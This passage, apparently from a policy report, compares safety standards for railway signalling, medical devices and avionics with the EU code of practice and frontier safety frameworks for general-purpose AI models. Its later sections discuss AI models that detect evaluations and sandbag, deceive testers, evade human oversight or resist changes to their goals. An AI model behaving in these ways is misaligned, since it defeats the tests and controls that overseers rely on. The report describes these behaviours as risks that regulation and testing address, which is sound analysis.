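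The system's service record could not have provided much reassurance that the restrictions would load correctly. At ten restarts a year from March 2011, the system would have restarted about 66 times before the incident. Even if the restrictions had loaded correctly every time, by the 3/n rule this record could rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 22 restarts.

One incident does not show how often the railway standards fail. RAIB thought a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the flaw, so the companies' departure from the standards was part of the problem. But the assessor and the client both knew, or could have known, about the departure, and GEST still entered service.

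The incident is also relevant to deception, because the signallers' evidence came from the system they were checking. GEST had no goals, and a second data path would have solved the problem. A tester who relies on a model's answers has the same problem, but a second source of evidence that the model cannot influence is harder to find.

RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, warned that it can be hard to understand how a component might fail when a company buys it off the shelf or takes it from another application. A company that builds a product on another developer's general-purpose model has the same difficulty. RAIB recommended a mandatory procedure for Network Rail to follow as a client. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2023) reported that the rail regulator had closed this recommendation.

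### The Therac-25 overdoses

The best-known software failure in medicine happened before any of the current medical standards existed. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known cases between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. According to Create Digital, an Australian engineering magazine, the machine had no hardware interlocks (physical devices that would have stopped the beam when the software failed).

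The manufacturer had analysed the machine's hazards in 1983, but left out any software errors that remained after testing, which turned out to be the main cause of harm. It could therefore calculate very low probabilities for the events that later injured patients.

Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 unusual because it involved coding errors. They wrote that in most computer-related accidents, the requirements had omitted something or mishandled particular conditions, as later happened with GEST. Looking back 30 years later, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that still exist.

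ISO published the first full edition of ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices, in 2000. IEC 62304, on the life cycle of medical device software, followed in 2006.

### How ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 work

ISO 14971 separates a hazard from the events that expose someone to it. An infusion pump, for example, delivers a drug into a patient's body at a set rate. The drug is a hazard because too much of it can kill. Suppose a nurse enters a rate of 10, but the pump registers the zero twice and runs at 100. The patient is now in a hazardous situation, which may or may not lead to harm. The manufacturer can estimate the two probabilities separately and multiply them:

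probability of harm = P₁ × P₂

Here P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P₂ is the probability that it then causes harm. If one setting in 100,000 produces an unnoticed overdose, and one such overdose in 20 causes serious harm, the risk of serious harm is one in 2 million per setting.

The manufacturer compares this figure with its own criteria. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer reduces it in the order that ISO/IEC TR 5469 also uses, with safer design first and warnings last. If the remaining risk still exceeds the criteria, the manufacturer may accept it if the medical benefits outweigh it. The manufacturer must also collect information after the device goes on sale and reassess the risks if necessary.

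ISO 14971 is clearer than Guide 51 about intentional misuse, which matters for uplift. A note to its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse states that such misuse can be intentional. But its comparison of benefits and risks does not transfer well to AI models, because a patient who bears the risk of a pump usually benefits from the treatment too, whereas the victims of a weapon may gain nothing from the model that helped someone build it.

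Manufacturers can rarely estimate the probability that a software fault will lead to a hazardous situation (P₁). IEC 62304 therefore requires them to assume that the software will fail and to classify it by the harm that could follow. Since a 2015 amendment, they also take account of safeguards outside the software in this classification.

| Class | Harm the software could contribute to | Main development work |
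|---|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk | Planning, requirements, system testing and problem handling |
| B | Injury that is not serious | The same, plus architecture and tests of software units and their integration |
| C | Death or serious injury | The same, plus detailed design and stricter checks of each unit |

Software for a machine like the Therac-25 would be in class C, unless hardware interlocks made the remaining risk acceptable. Like a SIL, the class determines how carefully the manufacturer must develop the software, but not how safe the result is.

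IEC 62304 developed from AAMI SW68, a 2001 US standard that adapted ISO/IEC 12207, a general standard on software life cycles. Writers on functional safety often describe it as the medical version of IEC 61508, just as ISO 26262 is the car version, but that description of IEC 62304 is mostly wrong. An annex to IEC 62304 explains why the committee did not follow IEC 61508 more closely. The committee left risk analysis to ISO 14971, used three classes based on severity instead of four SILs, and did not prescribe tables of techniques. The standard does mention IEC 61508 as a source of good methods.

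Medical devices have layered standards that do not rest on generic functional safety standards. ISO 14971 sets out the general risk management process, IEC 62304 adds requirements for software, and other standards cover particular devices. The standard for infusion pumps, IEC 60601-2-24, dates from 1998, but pumps continued to cause problems in the following decade.

### The infusion pump initiative

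From 2005 to 2009, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with infusion pumps. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) reports more than 500 deaths among them. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010) records that companies recalled infusion pumps 87 times in those years. In 14 of those recalls, there was a reasonable probability that the pump would cause serious harm or death.

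Hospitals and other healthcare settings had an estimated 2 million or more of these pumps in 2006, so FDA received roughly one report a year for every 180 pumps. A report does not prove that the pump caused the event, and user error may have caused some of the events. But FDA concluded that many of the events were related to poor design and engineering, and that the problems occurred across manufacturers and pump types.

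The most common problems were software defects, confusing user interfaces, and mechanical or electrical failures. Some pumps failed to sound an alarm when something was wrong, and others gave false alarms. In one case, a software problem made a pump occasionally register a single keystroke as several, as in the earlier example. Some screens did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms.

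The FDA had mostly dealt with these failures case by case, and acknowledged that this was inadequate. It did not report how many of the manufacturers followed ISO 14971, so its figures cannot show whether the standard failed or companies applied it badly. They do show that the same kinds of failure can persist for years in a sector with a general risk standard, a product standard and a regulator.

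In April 2010, FDA proposed that manufacturers submit much more evidence about the safety of each infusion pump. The final version, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), recommends a safety case. The manufacturer makes a claim, such as that the pump will not deliver an overdose after a keying error. It supports the claim with evidence, such as test results, and gives an argument for why the evidence is sufficient.

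FDA also names four hazards that every safety case should address: errors in delivering a drug, the wrong treatment, biological or chemical contamination, and physical injury. Eight further tables give examples of more specific hazards and their causes, from a flat battery to a patient who tampers with the settings. One entry describes users who ignore warnings because the pump displays them too often. Manufacturers should add any other hazards that apply to their own design.

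Pump manufacturers should also provide a separate argument that their hazard analysis is complete. Such an argument does not guarantee that the analysis found every hazard, so FDA reviewers compare the manufacturer's arguments with reports about pumps already in use. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a completeness argument. If a standard for general-purpose models did, a developer would have to explain how it searched for dangerous abilities, which would be hard for a developer that had not considered weapons.

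FDA's guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers may satisfy the law in another way. But they have a strong reason to follow the guidance, because they need FDA's clearance to sell a new pump. To get clearance, a manufacturer normally has to show that the pump is as safe and effective as one already on the market. This gives FDA a standard of acceptable risk without a numerical limit. A similar rule for successive AI models would need a fixed baseline for uplift.

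In a pilot programme covering 30 submissions made between April 2010 and August 2012, the FDA found that safety cases led to more clearances and fewer withdrawn applications. They did not significantly change the FDA's review time, but manufacturers took longer to answer its questions. From November 2011, the FDA also inspected all 20 registered manufacturers of infusion pumps, and it reported that inspection findings improved overall. These results concern paperwork and company practice, and do not show whether fewer patients came to harm.

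### Approving changes to learning software in advance

Medical regulators have also had to deal with software that changes after approval. A US manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its software every few months could spend much of its time applying for clearance.

In December 2022, the US Congress allowed FDA to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application, as long as it follows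 the plan.

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided the program still detects at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If the retrained program detects only 93%, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan. If the manufacturer wants the program to detect tumours as well, the manufacturer must submit a new application.

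Such a plan suits software with a known task and a measurable result. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all the abilities the next round of training will produce. It could still commit to testing each version for weapons uplift and asking for approval again if the result exceeded a limit. However, the developer would not need approval for the plan unless the law gave a regulator the power to require it.

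ISO 14971 has no special rules for machine learning, but in 2023 the US and British standards bodies AAMI and BSI published guidance on how to apply it there, as AAMI TIR34971 and BS/AAMI 34971. ISO has taken up the same subject in ISO/TS 24971-2. The AAMI and BSI guidance keeps the ISO 14971 process but adds prompts about biased or unsuitable data, users who trust the software too much, and systems that change as they learn. Most of these prompts concern software that gives wrong or unfair answers. They could help with a medical chatbot that overstates its confidence, but they are less useful for a model whose correct answers are dangerous.

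### Who listed the hazards, set the limits and checked

Railway and medical device companies do much of the work of finding hazards themselves, but they have less freedom than a company that follows only ISO/IEC 42001.

| | Railway signalling | Infusion pumps in the United States | AI model under ISO/IEC 42001 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lists the hazards? | European specifications name the main hazard; the supplier looks for its causes | FDA names four hazards and gives many examples; the manufacturer adds others | The developer |
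| Who sets acceptable risk? | European specifications set a maximum rate for the main hazard | The manufacturer sets criteria, and FDA compares the pump with one already on sale | The developer |
| Who checks? | A validator, an independent assessor, the client and the authorities | FDA, through reviews and inspections | An auditor, who checks the management system |

The Cambrian incident shows that a named hazard and a numerical limit are not enough if checkers do not look closely at how the hazard could arise. The FDA had reports on infusion pumps from the whole industry, which no single manufacturer had, and could see that companies were repeating one another's mistakes.

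Products in both sectors also have a bounded function. A signalling system has to keep trains at safe speeds and a safe distance apart, and a pump has to deliver the right drug at the right rate. FDA could therefore group a pump's hazards under four headings. A committee could name weapons uplift and deception as hazards for every general-purpose model, but it could not expect a short list to cover everything such a model might do.

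Both sectors also require official approval before use. Railway authorities authorise new signalling systems, although they rely heavily on assessors' reports, and FDA can refuse to clear a pump. No regulator approves each general-purpose model the way FDA clears each new pump. If a standards committee published a hazard list like FDA's for these models, a developer could ignore it unless a law, contract or customer required its use.

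FDA also had years of adverse event reports to draw on when it wrote its guidance. Comparable evidence on weapons uplift would come only from attacks, so a committee would have to rely on experiments and expert judgement.

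## Studies of whether following process standards makes things safer

The FDA could show that infusion pump makers improved their paperwork and inspection results, but not that fewer patients were harmed. Most sectors with process standards similarly lack evidence that harm fell. Workplace safety is an exception, because injuries are common enough for researchers to compare injury rates at certified and uncertified companies. The evidence on software standards is much weaker.

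### Injuries at certified workplaces

OHSAS 18001 was a management system standard for health and safety at work, and ISO later based ISO 45001 on it. Like other standards of that type, it set no limit on injuries. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined US Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data on individual workplaces with certification records from 1995 to 2016, supplied by some of the world's largest certification bodies.

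Certified workplaces could have fewer injuries because certification makes them safer, or because safe workplaces are more likely to seek certification. The researchers found both. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, which is a selection effect. To isolate the effect of the standard, the researchers matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones whose recorded characteristics made them about as likely to certify, then compared how injuries changed in the two groups. They estimate that certification reduced the number of injuries and illnesses by 20%, and the number that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

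Suppose injuries fall from 10 a year to 7.2 at a certified factory, and from 10 to 9 at a matched uncertified one. The certified factory would probably have reached 9 without the standard, so the standard's estimated effect is the fall from 9 to 7.2, or 20%. Comparing the certified factory only with its own earlier record would give 28%.

The selection effect is useful to a customer but not to a government. If factories that seek certification average 8 injuries a year while others average 10, and certification then cuts injuries by 20%, the certified factories end up averaging 6.4. A customer who chooses a certified supplier gets a factory with 36% fewer injuries than the uncertified ones. A government that required every factory to certify could expect a 20% reduction at most, and probably less if reluctant owners did the minimum.

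Matching can account only for recorded differences. A new manager who cares about safety might apply for a certificate and also replace dangerous machinery. If nobody recorded the replacement, the estimated effect of the standard would include the effect of the new machinery.

The same problem affects an earlier study of 211 US-listed manufacturers certified to OHSAS 18001. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, found that safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability all improved by more than expected after certification. The gains were larger in complex operations and those where trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. The researchers attribute the gains to certification. But a safety standard would not obviously increase sales, so some of these companies may have become better managed around the time they certified.

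Company closures can also distort the results. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied ISO 9001, the quality management standard, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted the standard were far less likely to go out of business. A later comparison of injuries can include only companies still operating. If the companies that closed were more dangerous, the remaining uncertified companies would look safer than the original group, and researchers would underestimate the standard's benefit.

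### Certificates without a change in practice

Results could also vary widely between workplaces around an average reduction of 20%. If half of the certified workplaces changed nothing, the other half would need to cut injuries by 40% to produce the same average. Researchers who study management standards have long suspected that some companies write the required documents and carry on as before.

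The Common Criteria is an international scheme under which independent laboratories evaluate the security of IT products at seven levels of assurance. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a National Research Council report by a committee of US experts, describes how a software company typically obtained a certificate. The company hired a specialist contractor to examine the existing product and write the documents and tests that the scheme required. It could often leave troublesome features out of the version under evaluation. A second team of evaluators then read the documents and reviewed the tests. A product could pass without the evaluators understanding in depth how it worked, and without its programmers changing how they wrote code.

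Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated at level 4, the highest that commercial products usually reached. The evaluation cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after release. Users discovered many security vulnerabilities before and after Microsoft received the certificate. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft's engineers analysed likely attacks during development and used tools to find coding errors. Even before it was certified, that version had about half Windows 2000's rate of critical vulnerabilities.

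The committee explains that evaluators focused on security features, such as access controls, while attackers could exploit a mistake anywhere in the code. It compares this to judging a building's security by its door locks when burglars look for any unguarded way in.

This is a single comparison of two versions of a product, and a committee member took part in it at Microsoft. The number of known vulnerabilities also depends on how hard people look for them. But the committee reports a similar result for databases, where a product with several certificates had more vulnerabilities than one with none. The committee found no evidence that evaluated products were generally more secure.

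### Assurance levels and the C-130J

Aviation has a stricter regime. DO-178B, published in 1992, became the usual standard worldwide for software in civil aircraft. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect the aircraft's operation. If the extra work required at higher levels is effective, Level A software should contain fewer errors than Level B software.

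The C-130J Hercules, a military transport aircraft ordered by the British Ministry of Defence, contained many safety-critical software systems, so the ministry commissioned an independent static analysis of their code (Granville and Harrison, 1998). According to *SPARK*, a Praxis Critical Systems company brochure, analysts found significant safety-critical errors in code already certified at Level A. They found no statistically significant difference in the rate of remaining errors between Levels A and B.

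In *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, Andy German (2003) also reported no such difference in military aircraft software, from flight control to anti-skid brakes, and found that the programming language mattered much more.

| Language | Average anomalies per 1,000 lines | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| C | 26 to 167 | 500 |
| Pascal | 50 | 167 |
| Ada | 25 | 50 |
| Lucol | 12.5 | Not given |
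| SPARK, a restricted form of Ada | 4 | Not given |

Most anomalies were minor, and only about 1% had safety implications. At the average rate for Ada, 100,000 lines of code would contain 2,500 anomalies, about 25 of them relevant to safety. Praxis sold SPARK and had an interest in publicising its advantage. Praxis puts SPARK's error rate at a tenth of Ada's, but the table suggests about a sixth.

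The National Research Council relied on an earlier version of these findings, published in German and Mooney's *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (2001). The main additional requirement at Level A is a demanding form of test coverage. For example, if the software acts only when two conditions are both true, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The Council's committee took the similar error rates as a sign that this requirement did little to expose serious defects. In a survey the committee cites, 59% of respondents said such testing rarely revealed errors, and 12% said it never did.

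Dewi Daniels, a software safety engineer who helped with the C-130J analysis, disputes this reading. In *Thorough Test Suite*, a mailing-list message, Daniels (2019) calls the published analysis flawed and mentions pressure to meet deadlines. In another message, *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, Daniels recalls that the defects fell into about seven categories, ranging from faults affecting flight safety to spelling mistakes in documents. Daniels also recalls that analysts often examined the code before its developers had finished testing it. If so, the comparison could not show what the additional tests at Level A achieved, because the developers had not yet run all of them. Daniels's recollection of the timing conflicts with Praxis's account, in which the analysis followed certification.

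Stroud's *Experience with static analysis* (2026) supports Daniels's caution about raw counts. It describes the analysis of a mature, widely used industrial control system. The tool reported 2,462 possible defects, or about 15 per 1,000 lines, but after expert review only eight significant ones remained, or 0.07 per 1,000 lines. One timing error would occur about once every 20 years on a single device, which makes it almost impossible to find by testing, but about every four months at a site with 60 devices.

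Even a perfect comparison of Levels A and B would reveal little about the effect of DO-178B as a whole, because both groups of developers followed most of the same procedures and no group worked without the standard. Neither Praxis nor Andy German gives separate error rates for the two levels, so readers cannot judge how large a difference the analysts might have missed.

In its summary, published by the National Academies, the committee calls claims of extraordinary dependability based on following a process "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". This broader conclusion does not depend on the C-130J. The committee wants developers to state what they claim about a particular system and support those claims with evidence, much as in a safety case.

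### Why better evidence is hard to get

Graydon and Holloway argue in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that a society that relies on untested standards is already experimenting with them, but without collecting the data needed to learn from the result. The two NASA researchers organised a workshop in May 2014 on how to do better. The participants had no agreed definition of an effective standard. A standard might reduce uncertainty about how a system will behave, prevent particular mistakes, make developers more competent or keep incompetent ones out. It might also work mainly by giving certifiers the power to demand a safer design, in which case even a vague standard could be effective with a good certifier.

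Accidents are the most direct measure of safety, but aircraft designers aim to make some kinds so rare that none occurs in the lifetime of a fleet. Researchers could count software failures instead, but these are hard to find. A failed program leaves no broken parts to examine, and often only the manufacturer has the records and expertise to explain what happened. The National Research Council cites a 1986 US government study of more than 1,000 medical device failures, only 1% of which hospitals and others had reported to the FDA.

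Companies also keep much of the evidence confidential. *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014) draws on examples from assessors who had seen problems in products declared to conform, but non-disclosure agreements kept the assessors from giving details. Graydon and Holloway suggest that companies could give their data to a trusted intermediary, who would remove identifying details before passing it to researchers.

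Civil aviation has no comparable control group either, because nearly all developers of airliner software follow the same standard.

Experiments could fill part of the gap. Researchers can plant known errors in a program and count how many each group of reviewers finds. For AI, they might hide a dangerous ability in a model and test whether teams following one standard find it more often than teams following another. But professionals have little time to volunteer, so the tasks must be small, and the results may not apply to full-scale projects. Such an experiment would also measure only how well teams find the kinds of hazard the researchers thought to plant.

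### The safety record of aviation software

Defenders of process standards can point to aviation's safety record. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) notes that more than 22,000 certified jet aircraft were in service and that investigators had not attributed the loss of any aircraft carrying passengers to a software failure. Daniels calls this a "comforting and surprising result", but is concerned that there was still no statistical evidence for the standard after 22 years.

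The record is evidence that an industry can follow a process standard and produce very safe software. But it counts only failures in which software did not meet its requirements. In a fatal 1993 accident in Warsaw, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway and its wheels skidded instead of turning. According to the National Research Council, the software therefore did not detect the landing and prevented the pilot from slowing the aircraft. Accidents like this do not count against DO-178B, because the standard covers whether software meets its requirements and leaves others to decide whether those requirements are safe.

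Several factors besides the standard may also deserve credit. Airlines are powerful customers, investigators examine accidents thoroughly, and manufacturers face strict rules and legal liability. The computer scientist John Rushby, whom Daniels quotes, thinks DO-178B is effective because its requirements draw on experience and companies follow them diligently, but he suspects safety culture and conservatism contribute too. Some participants in the NASA workshop thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without their standards.

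A standard may also work partly by changing culture. An engineer at a large US computer company told the National Research Council that managers who were forced to spend money on safety became more open to better practices in general. If so, researchers who treated culture as a separate cause would underestimate the standard's effect.

Comparing aviation with computer security helps separate the effect of a standard from the effect of the conditions it is used in. DO-178B, for avionics software, and the Common Criteria, for computer security, both set stricter requirements at higher levels. The committee reports that avionics certification is held in high regard but calls security certification "a dismal failure". The two schemes differ in content and in the conditions they operate under. Aviation regulators certify the whole aircraft, and software faults in flight mostly appear by chance,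 whereas attackers deliberately search for faults in computer security. A company that voluntarily adopts a process standard gets the document without the regulators, investigators and experience that accompany it in aviation.

### From workplace injuries to weapons and deception

The workplace studies are the most encouraging evidence for AI developers because they concern the same type of standard as ISO/IEC 42001. An AI management system might well reduce frequent harms, such as leaks of personal data or unfair decisions, because staff can count them, look for causes and check whether a change has helped. Workplace safety managers can learn from injuries in the same way, which may be how certification reduces them.

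A company has no such feedback for a catastrophic attack that has not happened. It may see attempts to get around its filters, and a management system could help it respond to those. But it cannot tell from its own records whether its model has raised a novice's chance of building a weapon, and a deceptive model could make those records look reassuring.

Researchers would also struggle to detect any benefit by counting attacks. Suppose certification reduced harmful events by 20%, the same proportion as in the workplace study. If events occur independently and the two groups are equally exposed, researchers would need about 350 events in the uncertified group and 280 in the certified group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A few hundred workplaces could have that many injuries in about a year, but researchers could not wait for 630 mass-casualty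 attacks. Few companies train the most capable models, so researchers also could not find uncertified companies that closely match the certified ones.

Computer security is a closer parallel for weapons uplift, because attackers there also search for ways past the safeguards. The Windows comparison is weak evidence, but the improvement there came from work on likely attacks and specific coding errors. An AI developer would do the equivalent by testing how much its model helps a would-be attacker and strengthening the safeguards that fail, whether or not a certificate requires it.

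## Standards and codes written for general-purpose models

A developer that tests for weapons uplift before anyone requires it has to choose its own test and decide what result is too high. Since 2023, companies, governments and standards committees have been writing rules for general-purpose models that settle some of these questions. The most detailed of these is a code of practice for companies that sell advanced models in the European Union.

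### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks that come with these models' advanced abilities and could harm people on a large scale. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how to do this in ten commitments.

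Independent experts drafted the code, which is voluntary. The European Commission's web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the AI Act and demonstrate their compliance in another way. Signing does not give a company the presumption of compliance, which the Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards.

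Few signatories are likely to need the safety chapter. Its drafters said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training to help identify these companies' models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and recall them took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies have another year to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance.

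### Named risks, capabilities and propensities

A company that follows the chapter goes through much the same loop as in ISO 31000. The main difference is in identifying risks, because the company does not have full control over the list. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, providers must always assess four:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
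- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The company must then look for other systemic risks. The code suggests areas to consider, from major accidents to the concentration of power, and also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

The definition of the weapons risk includes uplift, meaning "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". A model can therefore pose this risk without malfunctioning. The definition also explicitly covers malicious users, while Guide 51 leaves it unclear whether they are covered.

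The code distinguishes a model's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. A model that can write a convincing lie for a novelist has the capability to deceive, but it may have no propensity to lie to its testers. Capabilities matter most for uplift, since the user supplies the bad intention, but a company assessing deception has to examine both. The code lists 14 capabilities, including evading human oversight and knowing when someone is evaluating the model, and ten propensities, such as resisting changes to its goals. It also covers affordances, which are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, for example by giving it tools.

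The glossary's definition of deception covers a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. None of the general standards describes this. But deception appears among the possible causes of losing control, not among the four risks that every company must assess, so a company could argue that deception is unlikely to make it lose control of its own model. The testing rules are firmer, because they require companies to minimise the risk that a model deceives them during an evaluation.

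### Tiers, forecasts and model reports

For each of the four named risks, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. It must then explain which safeguards each tier requires and why they keep the risk acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model and users who get past the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must deal with it before proceeding.

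The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached. It could give a range of dates or a probability, such as a 30% chance within six months. ISO 31000 includes guidance on watching for emerging risks but has no requirement like this. A forecast gives staff time to build safeguards, and regulators can later check it. If a company's models often reached new tiers within weeks of the company saying this was unlikely, its claims about safety margins would deserve less trust.

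Before release, the company writes a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that justification. It compares the risk with and without safeguards and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, though the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can show what a test looked like, but if a model behaved deceptively in one trial in a hundred, they would include an example only about 5% of the time.

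The company normally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if its model contributed to a severe disruption of critical infrastructure and within ten days if the model contributed to a death.

Some of the code resembles a management system standard. Companies have to assign responsibility for risk at every level and give the people responsible enough money, staff and computing power. One way to comply is to appoint a senior risk officer who does not also run research or products. The code allows companies to rely on international standards that cover the same requirements. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore help a company show that it meets this part of the code, though it would help little with the tiers or the evaluations.

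### If Company B signed the code

Company B, in the earlier example, held a certificate without having considered weapons. If it signed the code and its model was advanced enough, it would have to include CBRN weapons in its list of risks, whatever its own objectives were. Its staff would write misuse scenarios and then set risk tiers. They might set the limit at a two-percentage-point increase in a novice's chance of success, or at ten points if they were willing to defend that to the AI Office.

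The code mentions human uplift studies as one of several ways to evaluate a model, along with question sets. Company B could therefore skip the trial with about 1,540 participants and test the model on virology exam questions instead. The company would have to draw out as much of the model's capability as a skilled attacker could, and give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards. Outside evaluators would also have to test the model, unless the company had searched for qualified ones and found none, or the model was no riskier than one it had already assessed.

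Company B must then estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a word such as "moderate" is enough, so the company need not say how many people it expects to attempt an attack.

To address deception, the testing rules also require Company B to use state-of-the-art methods to prevent sandbagging and to show that its results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. An evaluator could use these requirements to ask what share of the trials the model recognised as tests. Under the earlier formula, that share determines how much evidence a clean record provides, but the code does not set a maximum.

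| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 | Safety chapter of the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| May a company consider uplift? | Yes | Yes |
| Must it? | Arguably, as foreseeable misuse | Yes, for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks |
| Is there a measure and a limit? | No | The company sets measurable tiers and justifies them to the AI Office |
| May a company consider deception? | Yes | Yes |
| Must it? | No | Yes when testing the model; otherwise as a possible cause of losing control |
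| Is there a measure and a limit? | No | The company must use state-of-the-art methods, with no set limit |

The code therefore meets the measurement criterion, but less strongly than the FDA's rules for pumps. Like a pump manufacturer, the company has to make a structured argument to an outside regulator. But the FDA must clear a pump before it can be sold, whereas a company can release a model without the AI Office's approval. In some cases it can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late.

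### Documents in preparation

Several committees are working on documents that could supply tests or limits.

| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| INCITS 5942 | Managing the unique risks of frontier AI | Seeking contributors, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Testing generative AI | Proposal, April 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Guidance on the risks of generative AI | Planned for January 2027 |
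| European standards for general-purpose models | The AI Act's rules for models | Commission has delayed the start |

INCITS, a US committee for information technology standards, is closest to writing a specialised standard like ISO 26262. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says the work will cover the whole risk management process for the most advanced general-purpose systems. The announcement gives advanced cyber and biological threats as examples but does not mention deception. The standard's value for uplift will depend on whether the committee writes requirements ("shall") or recommendations ("should") for those threats, and whether it sets a limit.

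According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), Singapore's proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, would standardise benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The aim is to make results comparable across organisations. This would help with the shifting baselines for uplift, although a model that detects a standard test could produce the same misleading results in every laboratory that uses it. ISO standards usually take several years to develop.

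ISO/IEC TS 25568, the guidance that China's standards body proposed, would mainly help companies that do not already know about weapons risks.

Government institutes have moved faster on testing by publishing guidance instead of standards. A network of institutes from nine countries and the EU completed its first best-practice document on evaluation in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced models.

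MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the European Commission wants to test the code before starting on standards for general-purpose models. One argument for waiting is that a standard written now would lock in tests that researchers still disagree about. But waiting leaves model developers with no harmonised standard to follow, and the most detailed rules remain voluntary.

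### Capability thresholds in place of risk

The idea of tiers came from AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frontier safety frameworks in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include both, describes such frameworks as adding scrutiny of the most severe risks to ordinary risk management. The frameworks also have to address abilities that no model yet has.

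A capability threshold is simpler than an estimate of risk. Suppose N people a year try to build a weapon with a model's help, the model raises each person's chance of success by u, and a share s of them get past its safeguards. If each person makes one attempt, the expected number of additional successful attacks is

N × u × s

With an uplift of two percentage points and no safeguards, ten attempts would lead to 0.2 additional successes on average, and 1,000 attempts would lead to 20. A filter that stopped 90% of the attempts would reduce these figures to 0.02 and 2. A capability threshold is defined only by uplift, so whether a model crosses it doesn't depend on how many people would try.

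Companies have a reason to leave N out, because nobody knows its value and a made-up figure could make the result look more exact than it is. A test can at least give some evidence about u. But a threshold set without N still depends on a judgement about N and about how bad an attack would be, and outsiders cannot challenge that judgement if the company never writes it down.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company first states the most risk it will tolerate, as a probability and severity of harm. It then sets pairs of thresholds, one for how dangerous the model is and one for how well its safeguards must work. For example, if a model raises a novice's chance of carrying out an attack by two percentage points, its filter might have to stop 99% of skilled testers' attempts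 to get past it. The company models how attacks happen to show that each pair keeps the risk within the stated tolerance.

Thresholds change what companies do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company assesses whether a model has reached a threshold separately from whether its safeguards are sufficient. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed there. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Reaching this level triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards, even though nothing in Astra had malfunctioned. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent trigger.

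### SaferAI's ratings of company frameworks

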